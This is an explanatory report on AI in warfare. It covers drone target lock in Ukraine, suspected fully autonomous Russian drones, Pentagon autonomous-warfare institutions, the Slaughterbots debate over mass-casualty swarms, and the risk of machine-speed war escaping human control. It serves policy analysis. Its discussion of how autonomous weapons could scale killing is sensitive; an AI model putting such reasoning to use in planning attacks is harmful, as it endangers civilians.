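# The dangers of AI-driven warfare and how states have responded to them

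## What is military AI, and how much of it is already used in war?

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Much of it is routine. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) mentions equipment maintenance and supply lines as well as finding and striking targets faster. The public argument is about targeting. Writers, soldiers and researchers fear that machines will kill people no human selected, and that battles will move faster than commanders can follow. Some also expect governments to go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are likely to die. Most governments have voted for United Nations texts that name such dangers, but no treaty limits military AI.

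How worried we should be about military AI depends partly on how armies already use it, which is hard to determine. Armies keep secrets, manufacturers have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, and people use the word "autonomous" for anything from a drone that can hold its course without a pilot to one that finds and attacks people unaided.

### The main kinds

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or responses for a human to approve. Ukraine's army has one called Vezha, which examines live drone video inside Delta, the army's digital map of the battlefield. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says Vezha detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware, taking about 2.2 seconds per target (*The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war*, The Strategist, 2026). Other armies have used such software to generate long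 lists of people and buildings to strike.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call the lethal kind LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) and have argued for years about what the definition should cover. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is an explosive drone that circles an area until it detects a target and crashes into it. The Harpy finds and destroys radars whose exact positions were unknown at launch, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024).

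In a swarm, many drones coordinate with one another instead of each being steered by a person. The closest thing to a swarm reported in combat is the V2U, a Russian drone that appears to fly in groups and recognise others in its group by visual markings, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote the report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

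AI in nuclear command is software that helps detect missile launches, relay orders or advise leaders about nuclear weapons. The best-known forerunner is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. It predates modern AI, and by most accounts it left the final decision to launch to officers in a bunker.

The categories overlap because the same recognition software can put a box around a tank on an analyst's screen or steer a warhead into the tank. The two uses differ in what the person is doing at the time.

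### What the person does

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. Suppose a surveillance drone films the edge of a wood and software marks one shape as an armoured vehicle. Before an attack, a person or a machine must determine whether the shape is a vehicle, whose it is, and who else is near it. A person or a machine must then choose a weapon and direct it to the target, and may still call off the attack.

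With a "human in the loop", a person must approve each target before a weapon attacks it, but software may do everything else. The operator can study the video, ask for another angle, or check whether a nearby building is a farm. Whether they do depends on time, information and temperament. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn approval into a reflex. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that armies and arms makers have already stretched "human in the loop" from steering a weapon by hand to pressing a "go" button with little idea of what the software is doing or why.

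In a "human on the loop" system, the weapon selects a target and attacks it unless a human operator vetoes the attack. The veto is useful only if the operator can see what the weapon is aiming at, has enough time to react, and still has a working radio link. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon either fails to attack or attacks without supervision, depending on how its designers programmed it.

When the human is "out of the loop", people make all their decisions in advance. They choose a type of target, an area and perhaps a time limit, then launch the weapon. Nobody decides whether to strike a particular vehicle, and nobody is there to notice if a family car has pulled up beside it.

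Human control here means a person's practical ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force. The three loop positions are at best a rough guide to it. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote American policy on these weapons argues in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it may be time to drop the loop vocabulary, and complains that people keep citing a nonexistent American rule requiring a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not require one for each use of force. It asks, in wording quoted by AP, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On a natural reading, a commander who considers the circumstances and then releases a weapon into an area has exercised judgment, even if no human ever looks at the individual target.

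### Old weapons that already choose

The definition of an autonomous weapon also covers machines that navies have used for decades. The US Navy began fitting ships with the Phalanx gun in 1980. In its automatic mode, a radar detects an incoming missile, a computer determines whether it threatens the ship, and if so, the gun fires. The crew can switch the gun off, but they can't sensibly approve each burst because the missile will arrive in a few seconds.

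Homing missiles are harder to classify. Under American policy, today's precision-guided weapons count as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target and the missile follows it. Yet some anti-ship missiles switch on their seekers only near the end of the flight and home in on whatever then looks like a ship. During the Falklands war of 1982, Argentine pilots fired Exocet missiles at a group of British warships. Decoys drew the missiles off, and they hit the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, which no human had selected as a target. Even so, hardly anyone has called the Exocet a killer robot.

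So the boundary is a matter of degree, and it depends on what kind of object the weapon attacks, how large an area it searches and for how long, and how many civilians are likely to be in that area. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a warship in the open sea will rarely encounter civilians, but a drone that compares shapes in a town with stored pictures of trucks will encounter them constantly. A definition broad enough to cover the drone tends to cover the ship's gun as well, and no navy will give up that gun.

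To protect civilians, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. *Distinction* requires them to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precaution* requires them to do what is feasible to spare civilians: verify the target, choose the weapon and timing with care, give warning where circumstances allow, and cancel the attack if the facts change, which is possible only if a person or system can still stop it. Image recognition can help with part of distinction, such as telling a tank from a bus, but a soldier trying to surrender may look much like one who is still fighting. It helps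 far less with proportionality, because a camera image does not show how much a particular vehicle matters to the day's fighting.

### What drones do alone in Ukraine

Most of the current evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it concerns the last few seconds of a drone's flight. Both armies jam radio signals along the front, which cuts the links between drones and their pilots and blocks satellite navigation. A drone that depends entirely on its pilot then becomes useless. *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, treats this jamming as one of the main reasons for the turn to autonomy, a view that is widely accepted.

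In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for Ukraine's 413th Regiment of unmanned systems, describes the usual remedy for a lost link, which Ukrainians call target lock. The operator recognises a target in the video and marks it. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the video or command link. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone connected to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose contact when it dives steeply and its antenna no longer points at the satellites. Some drones also navigate by themselves before the dive, by comparing camera images with stored maps.

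This equipment is now common. Trench Art, a publication on military affairs, says it came into large-scale use on short-range explosive quadcopters in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones that strike behind the front in 2026. According to The Strategist, these fixed-wing drones, operating at depths beyond 100 kilometres, have badly disrupted Russian supply lines. Tsvok, who helps to run the programme he describes, counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front and more than 200 Ukrainian companies developing AI-enabled drones, but he gives no figure for the drones themselves.

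The most quoted evidence that target lock works comes from an earlier CSIS report by Bondar. According to Breaking Defense (2025), she found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that, with this technology, an attack takes one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures rest on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone manufacturers, so they are an informed estimate from people on one side, some of whom sell the equipment. A large improvement is easy to believe, since a drone that keeps flying after losing its signal will hit more often than one that does not, but the precise percentages deserve less trust. The Strategist notes that many makers rushed out AI targeting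 systems early in the war and that not all of them were effective. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for as little as $150, wants standard benchmarks for battlefield performance, which suggests that buyers do not yet have a reliable way to compare these products.

Zhluktenko says that humans remain significantly involved in every system now deployed, especially in choosing targets. The Decoder reports that no deployed application covers the whole chain from identifying a target to striking it. One specialist interviewed by UNN also says it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, but describes an operator guiding a drone to the area where the target is, after which the drone "begins searching for and identifying it independently". Another describes drones that carry a library of images of tanks and trucks and head for the closest match. Under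 the American definition, a weapon used in that way is autonomous. The sources seem to disagree less about what the drones do than about which weapons should be called autonomous.

In March 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that it can work with or without a pilot. This is a user's account of what the drone can do, and it doesn't show how often crews have let it fly without a pilot, or against what targets. Manufacturers can be more cautious than their customers. Irina Terekh, the chief executive of the missile and drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company's weapons still need a human in the loop for the final approach and that a human should make the last decision.

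The strongest evidence of machines choosing targets concerns Russian drones, and it comes largely from Ukrainians. Technicians who took apart intercepted V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no communication parts that would have let an operator control them. Bondar also cites reports that the drones fly where jamming blocks every signal, seem to select targets independently, and coordinate in groups. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and has kept refining its deployment despite civilian casualties.

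"Likely" seems right. Nobody can steer a drone that has no radio to receive instructions, but the missing radio would also fit a drone flying to coordinates loaded before launch, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The case for independent target selection therefore relies on the onboard computer and the observed behaviour.

In a second, more recent case, a Russian Molniya, a cheap strike drone, hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target with an AI system. The claim is plausible, because Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in drones and radio, had separately described new Molniya variants with onboard target recognition. But LB.ua does not identify who carried out the analysis, and the claim appears in the introduction to an interview with the communications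 director of The Fourth Law, a drone autonomy company. If the finding holds, it may be impossible to reconstruct why the software selected the petrol station.

### Libya in 2020, and the claim of a "first"

Newspapers had announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon long before the Zaporizhzhia strike, based on a 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. According to the panel, forces allied to the government in Tripoli used drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, to pursue the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops and convoys in 2020. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it labelled "fire, forget and find".

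That describes what the weapon could do. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously during the pursuit, or that one had killed anybody. It used the phrase "remotely engaged" for the attacks, which if anything suggests a human operator. The manufacturer, STM, later insisted that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button, although its earlier marketing had emphasized the weapon's autonomy.

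Simmons-Edler and colleagues repeat the claim that the Kargu-2 was used in Libya, and list it among the leading weapons that can identify and attack specific people using facial recognition. They also note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used autonomous modes in operations. By their count, at least 24 models of loitering munition existed across 16 countries by 2024, and manufacturers advertise many of them as having abilities that no outsider has seen in combat. Libya is best read as an early case of a weapon capable of autonomous attack being used in a war zone, though it is not known whether it operated autonomously there.

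In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, cited activists opposed to autonomous weapons as saying that armed drones able to strike independently had been used "in some select instances in conflict zones" but not widely deployed. Campaigners have reason to emphasize how widely these weapons are used, so their saying that wide deployment has not happened carries some weight. It also fits the evidence from Ukraine. Machines have very probably picked targets and killed people by now, but in the great majority of AI-assisted drone strikes on record, a person picked the target and software flew the drone the rest of the way.

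### Armies reorganise

That balance may not last, since the largest military powers are building institutions around autonomous weapons. Russia's federal and regional strategies treat drones and AI as overarching priorities. Bondar lists targets for 2030 that include a million drone specialists and an increase in the country's computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop, along with a plan to produce 130,000 larger drones a year. Russian developers adapt foreign models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen, and Moscow is not trying to match American or Chinese research. More than half of the AI-related components that investigators have recovered from Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States. This suggests that an army can field a good deal of autonomy without leading in AI.

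There is less public information about China, and it is older. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China, like Russia, has said it aims to begin a major automation of its forces between 2028 and 2030. They also describe work to make the Wing Loong family of drones less dependent on remote operators, and a national policy of "military-civil fusion" that has brought leading universities into weapons programmes. Wreckage has provided evidence of Russian autonomous weapons in combat, but similar evidence is lacking for China.

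The American changes are the easiest to follow because so many of the documents are public. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy for "military AI dominance". Breaking Defense describes several Pentagon projects, including Swarm Forge, which brings elite units together with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, and Agent Network, a set of semi-autonomous software agents for "battle management and decision support". A presidential memo in June told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* placed scattered drone programmes under the oversight of a single office. These include the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which began in late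 2025 with $225 million. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, which The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* notes is more than the request for the entire Marine Corps. The money has only been requested, not appropriated, but the amount gives an idea of the Pentagon's ambition.

On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Like US Cyber Command, it would be organised around a mission instead of a region, and it would have its own staff, budget and power to buy equipment, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The main reason Hegseth gives in his memo is that cheap, precise weapons in huge numbers now threaten the expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles on which the United States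 has long relied. The Army ordered its own autonomous systems command the next day, and wants to field autonomous systems, including artillery and combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028.

The joint command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead it and 1 October 2027 for its first operations. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a command under existing law, though the Senate must confirm its commander and the special budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in its version of the annual defence bill, but support in Congress "looks tenuous",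 according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not pass a law, the secretary can delegate the authorities already available, according to the November memo.

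## What would an age of AI-driven war look like, and could it make mass killing cheap?

Nobody has yet fought a war in which machines made most of the choices, so people have had to write scenarios of what one would be like. Computer scientists, military officers, lawyers and newspaper essayists have written many, and it helps to sort them by what goes wrong.

In scenarios of mass killing, a few people release a very large number of cheap weapons and kill a very large number of people. In scenarios about speed, automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than anyone can intervene, and a small clash becomes a "flash war". In nuclear scenarios, a false alarm or bad advice from software helps persuade a leader to launch. In scenarios of careless targeting, hurried staff approve strikes on people whom software wrongly identified as targets. Finally, machines may replace soldiers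 who could have died or refused orders, so that rulers lose little by starting wars or crushing protests.

These dangers call for different remedies. More reliable software would do much to prevent an unwanted war started by a false alarm. But it makes things worse when a few people set out to kill many, because it helps their weapons work as intended.

In their survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) think autonomous weapons need not be a catastrophe in themselves but could lead to one through misuse, accidents, loss of control or more frequent wars. They also warn of cyberattacks whose victims retaliate against the wrong country, and of commanders who blame war crimes on faulty software. Competition is the survey's unifying theme. If a government believes that automating its forces carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that holding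 back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war, it may well automate. Its rival may do the same, although both would prefer that neither did. The percentages are invented, so the example shows how sensible leaders could reach this outcome, but not how likely it is. The survey also describes the Libyan drones of 2020 as probably the first fully autonomous ones used in battle, which the UN panel's evidence does not establish.

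Michael Klare, who writes on war and peace, imagines a drone swarm with orders to destroy radars in some area. The drones work out tactics that nobody programmed and knock out communications that the enemy also uses for its nuclear forces. This is conceivable, but it would end in nuclear war only if the swarm could invent such tactics, its safeguards failed, it hit those particular communications, and the enemy mistook the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. Each step needs its own evidence, and each added detail makes the story less probable even as it makes it more gripping. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 percent.

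However, there may be many routes to the same disaster, so refuting one scenario doesn't refute the others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that some of their catastrophes are incompatible with each other, because their method is to ask what could go wrong. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*, describes humans losing their place on the battlefield altogether, and presents this as a thought piece about the next hundred years or so. The scenarios of killing at scale are easier to test, because several of their steps involve drones that armies are using now.

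### The letter and the film

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought the warning to a wide public with its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban.

The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that an arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead. Such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Every significant military power would mass-produce them, and they would eventually reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords. According to the letter, they would be ideal for assassination, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

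Most of this follows from the assumption that small drones need nothing like the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, which is hard to make and fairly easy to guard. The signatories also assumed that an arms race had not properly begun and that a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control" could still prevent it. They were broadly right about the timing and the race, as the American and Russian programmes show. Their prediction about terrorists and the black market is harder to assess.

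Two years later the institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the prediction into a short film, *Slaughterbots*. Russell presented it at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in November 2017. A cheerful chief executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. He boasts that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city, "the bad half". Unidentified attackers then kill politicians and student activists. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views, according to Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

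The film's scenario depends on drones that identify the right people almost without error, the lack of any working defence, and weapons that pass from their maker to murderers almost immediately. The letter's argument does not depend on any of these conditions.

### Attackers limited by money

The letter and the film share an argument about numbers, usually called scalability. According to the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), the main strategic effect of autonomous weapons comes from scalability more than from any superiority over human soldiers.

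Each piloted drone needs a pilot for as long as it flies, so an attacker who wants a thousand in the air at once has to recruit, train, house and pay roughly a thousand pilots. When Ukraine struck Russian bomber bases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said a corresponding number of operators had taken part. If drones find their own targets, the attacker doesn't need the pilots, and the size of the attack depends on how many drones the attacker can afford. According to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, Russell has suggested that a single person could kill many thousands this way.

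Pilots also have to be willing to attack. The Conversation's *Lethal autonomous weapons and World War III* points out that in the past, anyone who wanted to do harm on a large scale had to raise an army and persuade it to follow orders. Finding enough willing people was often a bigger obstacle than money. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide of 1994 relied heavily on cheap machetes, but they needed well over a hundred thousand people to take part. With weapons that need no operator, such organisers would have far fewer people to persuade.

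Even when weapons need no operators, someone must still buy them, store them, maintain them and get them to the place of attack, and each of those people can make mistakes, talk or get caught. Russell and his co-authors therefore go too far in calling unlimited numbers an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Zelensky said that the attack on the bomber bases took a year and a half to prepare. Autonomy would have removed the need for Ukraine's 117 operators, but not for most of that preparation.

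The size of the danger also depends on what happens after launch. The number of deaths is roughly the number of machines launched, times the share that get past the defences, times the share of those that find a person and work as intended. In a made-up example with 10,000 machines and one half for each share, 2,500 people die. If better defences let only one machine in twenty through, deaths fall to 250, and the attacker would have to launch 100,000 machines, at ten times the price, to get back to 2,500. This is why neither side of the debate can settle the question by looking only at the drones.

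The sum treats the share of drones that gets through as fixed, but for some defences it rises with the size of the attack. A wall or a net stops about the same share however many drones arrive, while a crew with guns or interceptors can stop only so many in the time it has. If the crews around a city can stop 500 drones, they will stop half of an attack by 1,000 but only a twentieth of an attack by 10,000. We therefore can't predict much about very large raids from good results against small ones. The last share in the sum also changes, because people take cover once they know what is happening.

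By the same arithmetic, the price in the *Slaughterbots* sales pitch is too low for current drones. To kill half of a city of a million people for $25 million, an attacker could spend at most $50 per drone if every drone succeeded, and $12.50 if only a quarter did, as in the first example. One Ukrainian company's guidance module alone costs $150. Prices may still fall a long way, but the film assumes that they already have.

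### Scharre against Russell

Within weeks of the film's release, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, published a rebuttal, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He called the film effective propaganda but said it failed as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The engineer Robert Marks reprinted the four assumptions in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018).

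He emphasised defences most. The American government was already working on ways to jam, hack, shoot down, burn out and entangle small drones, and he thought that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. He also expected defences to improve as the threat grew, telling Breaking Defense that a bigger danger gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures.

Scharre conceded that nothing could stop would-be terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and compared this to attackers driving cars into crowds. So he expected murders by autonomous drone, but doubted that anyone would manage a massacre of thousands.

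Russell and his co-authors replied in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, quoted at length in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018). The article pointed to the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition already in mass production, which came with a launcher for several at once. The Switchblade still needed a radio link, but the Pentagon was paying for research on drones that could hunt in groups with little contact. On defences, the article cited the Blitz, when Britain had every reason to stop German bombers but its countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective after 40,000 sorties in 1940 and 1941. It also noted that the Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, probably enough to buy millions of such weapons if a black market offered them.

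After the Blitz, Britain faced pilotless flying bombs called V-1s, which Germany began firing in June 1944. British gunners and fighter pilots were bringing down most of them by late August, about ten weeks later, but thousands of people had died by then. A V-1 also flew straight and was far easier to hit than a small drone in a street. This history gives some support to both Scharre's confidence in countermeasures and Russell's fear of what happens before they arrive.

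The $2 billion figure is weaker evidence. A group that governs territory and fights on several fronts can't spend its whole budget on one type of weapon. The calculation also assumes that a black-market seller would have millions of units to spare, which the reply needed to show.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Events have supported Russell on production. Ukraine makes millions of small attack drones, and *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) predicts that the output of such cheap "precision mass" will accelerate. But governments buy these drones to attack soldiers, vehicles and supply lines, and people still pick most of the targets. Scharre had called it unlikely that governments would mass-produce autonomous micro-drones to kill civilians in huge numbers, and none is known to have done so.

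Felix Choussat (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, has since argued that this comfort won't last. (Hendrycks, who advised him on the premise, directs the same centre, so the two works are not independent.) Armies keep people in charge of targeting partly because it is hard for software to tell friend from enemy through camouflage, decoys and smoke. An attacker willing to kill anyone doesn't need to make that distinction. Massacre may therefore need less capable software than war does, and the slow arrival of full autonomy at the front is a poor guide to when terrorists or a ruthless government could do without pilots.

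That is a good argument, but Choussat is less convincing when he treats the remaining work as mostly combining existing abilities. Getting separate abilities to work together in thousands of cheap machines is often the hard part of building a weapon. Even target lock, which only has to follow an object that a person has marked, took years of war to become common, and many early versions worked badly. Choussat suggests that huge, cheap swarms could be 5, 10 or 15 years away and thinks the exact date matters much less than being prepared, but ten extra years would matter a good deal to anyone building defences.

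Those defences have a mixed record. Choussat reports that three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. At that rate, 2,500 of the 10,000 machines in the earlier calculation would get through, and they would still have to find victims. But soldiers at the front expect drones and have equipment to stop them, while people in most cities do not. Much of the protection has also come from jamming control links, which does not stop a drone that can operate without one. Scharre listed jamming among the reasons for calm in 2017, but it has since become one of the main reasons for building autonomous drones.

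Ukrainians have hung miles of netting over roads and even in cities to stop drones, but nets protect only particular places and leave gaps between them. Shaan Shaikh of CSIS told The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* that defenders may prefer lasers or high-powered microwaves against large numbers of small drones because each shot costs less. A defence that spends more on each interception than the attacker spends on each drone may run out first. All of these tools are harder to use in cities, where buildings block the line of fire and missed shots can hit people. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, writes in Lawfare that governments can't leave secret military equipment all over a city or in police cars. He thinks defending cities is a hard research problem that governments should already be funding.

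Both men were partly right. Defences work and improve, but they protect armies first, and the first large attack on an unprepared city would probably meet little resistance. No evidence from these wars supports the claim about half a city. An attack that killed hundreds or thousands is much harder to rule out, at least if a state were behind it. States can already kill thousands of civilians with shells and missiles, so the change for them would be needing fewer people, choosing victims more precisely and perhaps hiding their responsibility.

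Scharre has come to argue for limits. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, he wrote that the technology for fully autonomous weapons "certainly exists". He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a total ban is unrealistic and that governments should adopt narrower measures.

### Should swarms count as weapons of mass destruction?

Russell says that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and terrorism, tested this claim in a study for a US Air Force research centre. He asked why governments treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a separate class, and found three reasons. These weapons can kill enormous numbers of people, can't spare civilians, and harm through unusual means such as disease or radiation.

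Kallenborn concluded that a swarm whose targets people choose is morally like any other long-range weapon. He judged what he calls an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm differently. Its owner can exceed any threshold of deaths by adding drones. Beyond a certain size, people could no longer direct the swarm, so software would have to pick the targets, and he doubted that software could soon tell a man with a rifle from a man with a rake in bad light. The swarm fails only the test of unusual means, because it kills with ordinary bullets and explosives, and he considered meeting the other two tests enough.

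START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, an announcement for a talk by Kallenborn, also rates the potential of swarms as comparable to that of chemical weapons and perhaps small nuclear weapons. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, makes a legal argument that the effects of swarms could match those of weapons of mass destruction.

If these swarms count as weapons of mass destruction, existing treaties would forbid them on the seabed and in orbit. Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants the United States to say that the treaties cover them. He also wants export controls and a debate about when the use of a swarm would justify military intervention. Support for intervening can depend heavily on which weapons have been used. In a 2012 poll he cites, 17 percent of Americans wanted their country to be militarily involved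 in Syria, but 63 percent would have supported involvement if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

Critics of the term "weapons of mass destruction" fear that it builds support for wars by grouping chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Kallenborn thinks the poll rebuts this, because the question named chemical weapons and support still rose. But the poll does not show how people would react to a swarm, and there are other reasons for caution. The American government has used at least 20 definitions of the term, and in 2003 President Bush justified invading Iraq by citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, quotes Bush's words from the eve of that war and still thinks the term is worth keeping. Widening the definition to include autonomous swarms would give governments another ground for going to war. That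 ground would be shaky, because an autonomous swarm may differ from a supervised one only in its code, and inspectors examining the wreckage might not be able to tell which they had found.

The argument from scale also has a problem. Kallenborn's example of a swarm that would pass any threshold is 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. Ten thousand aircraft with large bombs would pass it too, but a bomber fleet is not usually called a weapon of mass destruction. The swarm would differ in how few people it takes to launch it. Russell makes this point, and Kallenborn's case would be stronger if he included it among his three tests.

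Oddly, the film and the study also base their warnings on opposite qualities. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are terrifying because they kill exactly the people their owner wants dead, while Kallenborn applies his label to swarms because they can't tell people apart. He warns separately that a government bent on genocide might use software to pick out an ethnic group by appearance. Better recognition would increase that danger while weakening the argument from indiscriminate killing, so a label based on indiscriminate harm could exclude the weapon that people fear most.

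Kallenborn does not think swarms would make good deterrents. A deterrent works only if the enemy expects the weapon to get through, and there are many more ways to stop a drone than a nuclear missile. A Bard College inventory listed 537 counter-drone systems on the market when he wrote. Choussat disagrees, and expects weak states to want swarms because they could confine the damage to one city, which is harder with a disease and less reliable with gas. Kallenborn is comparing swarms with nuclear weapons, while Choussat is comparing them with biological and chemical ones, so a swarm could be a worse deterrent than a nuclear weapon and still appeal to a government that can't get one.

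### Armed groups

Armed groups have used drones for years. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, attackers sent about a dozen home-made armed drones against Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all, while a group called the Free Alawite Movement claimed to have destroyed an expensive air-defence launcher. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation of the group's claim. He describes the raid as the closest thing to a swarm attack on record at the time, but the drones did not communicate with each other as a true swarm would. As of 2020, no armed group was known to have developed a true swarm.

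Piloted drones have since spread widely. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) describes states and armed groups racing to mass-produce them, and discusses why full autonomy has not appeared. If well-funded armies have made so little use of full autonomy, armed groups have probably not used it at scale without anyone noticing. That is an inference, though, and a single attacker with a crude weapon of the kind Scharre expected could easily escape notice.

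Predictions about AI-driven war go well beyond the evidence. In Daily Maverick's *Dystopia rising*, Steven Boykey Sidley foresees an epidemic of citizens or terrorists launching swarms of cheap drones. He also mentions a rumour that a Middle Eastern country is planning a swarm of 10,000, but a rumour about a state's plans is not evidence of what terrorists can do.

In July 2026, readers of the online post *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argued over whether killer swarms would become widely available. One doubted that they would ever be an ordinary product, since no shop would sell them. Another replied that shops wouldn't be needed, because once major armies buy standard models in bulk, groups could smuggle them as they now smuggle guns and munitions.

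History supports the second reader's view. Kalashnikovs spread because governments made millions of them, gave them to allies and lost control of their stockpiles; hardly any guerrillas built their own. Iran has already supplied drones and missiles to armed groups that it supports. An armed group would therefore most likely get large numbers of autonomous weapons from a government, through a gift, a corrupt sale or a looted depot. If so, the scenario depends less on terrorists' skill than on how many such weapons governments build and how well they guard them. Software makes these weapons harder to guard, because a thief can copy a targeting program without removing the original.

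## Could fighting at machine speed escape human control?

Unlike a massacre by drone, which someone has to want, a war that grows out of control could begin between two governments that both want to avoid one, if each has weapons that react to the other's faster than any officer can step in.

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, called very fast fighting "hyperwar" in a 2017 article. In their definition, quoted by the American Security Project, human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. Soldiers use this loop to describe how a fighter notices something, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out. The side that completes the loop faster has an advantage because its enemy keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

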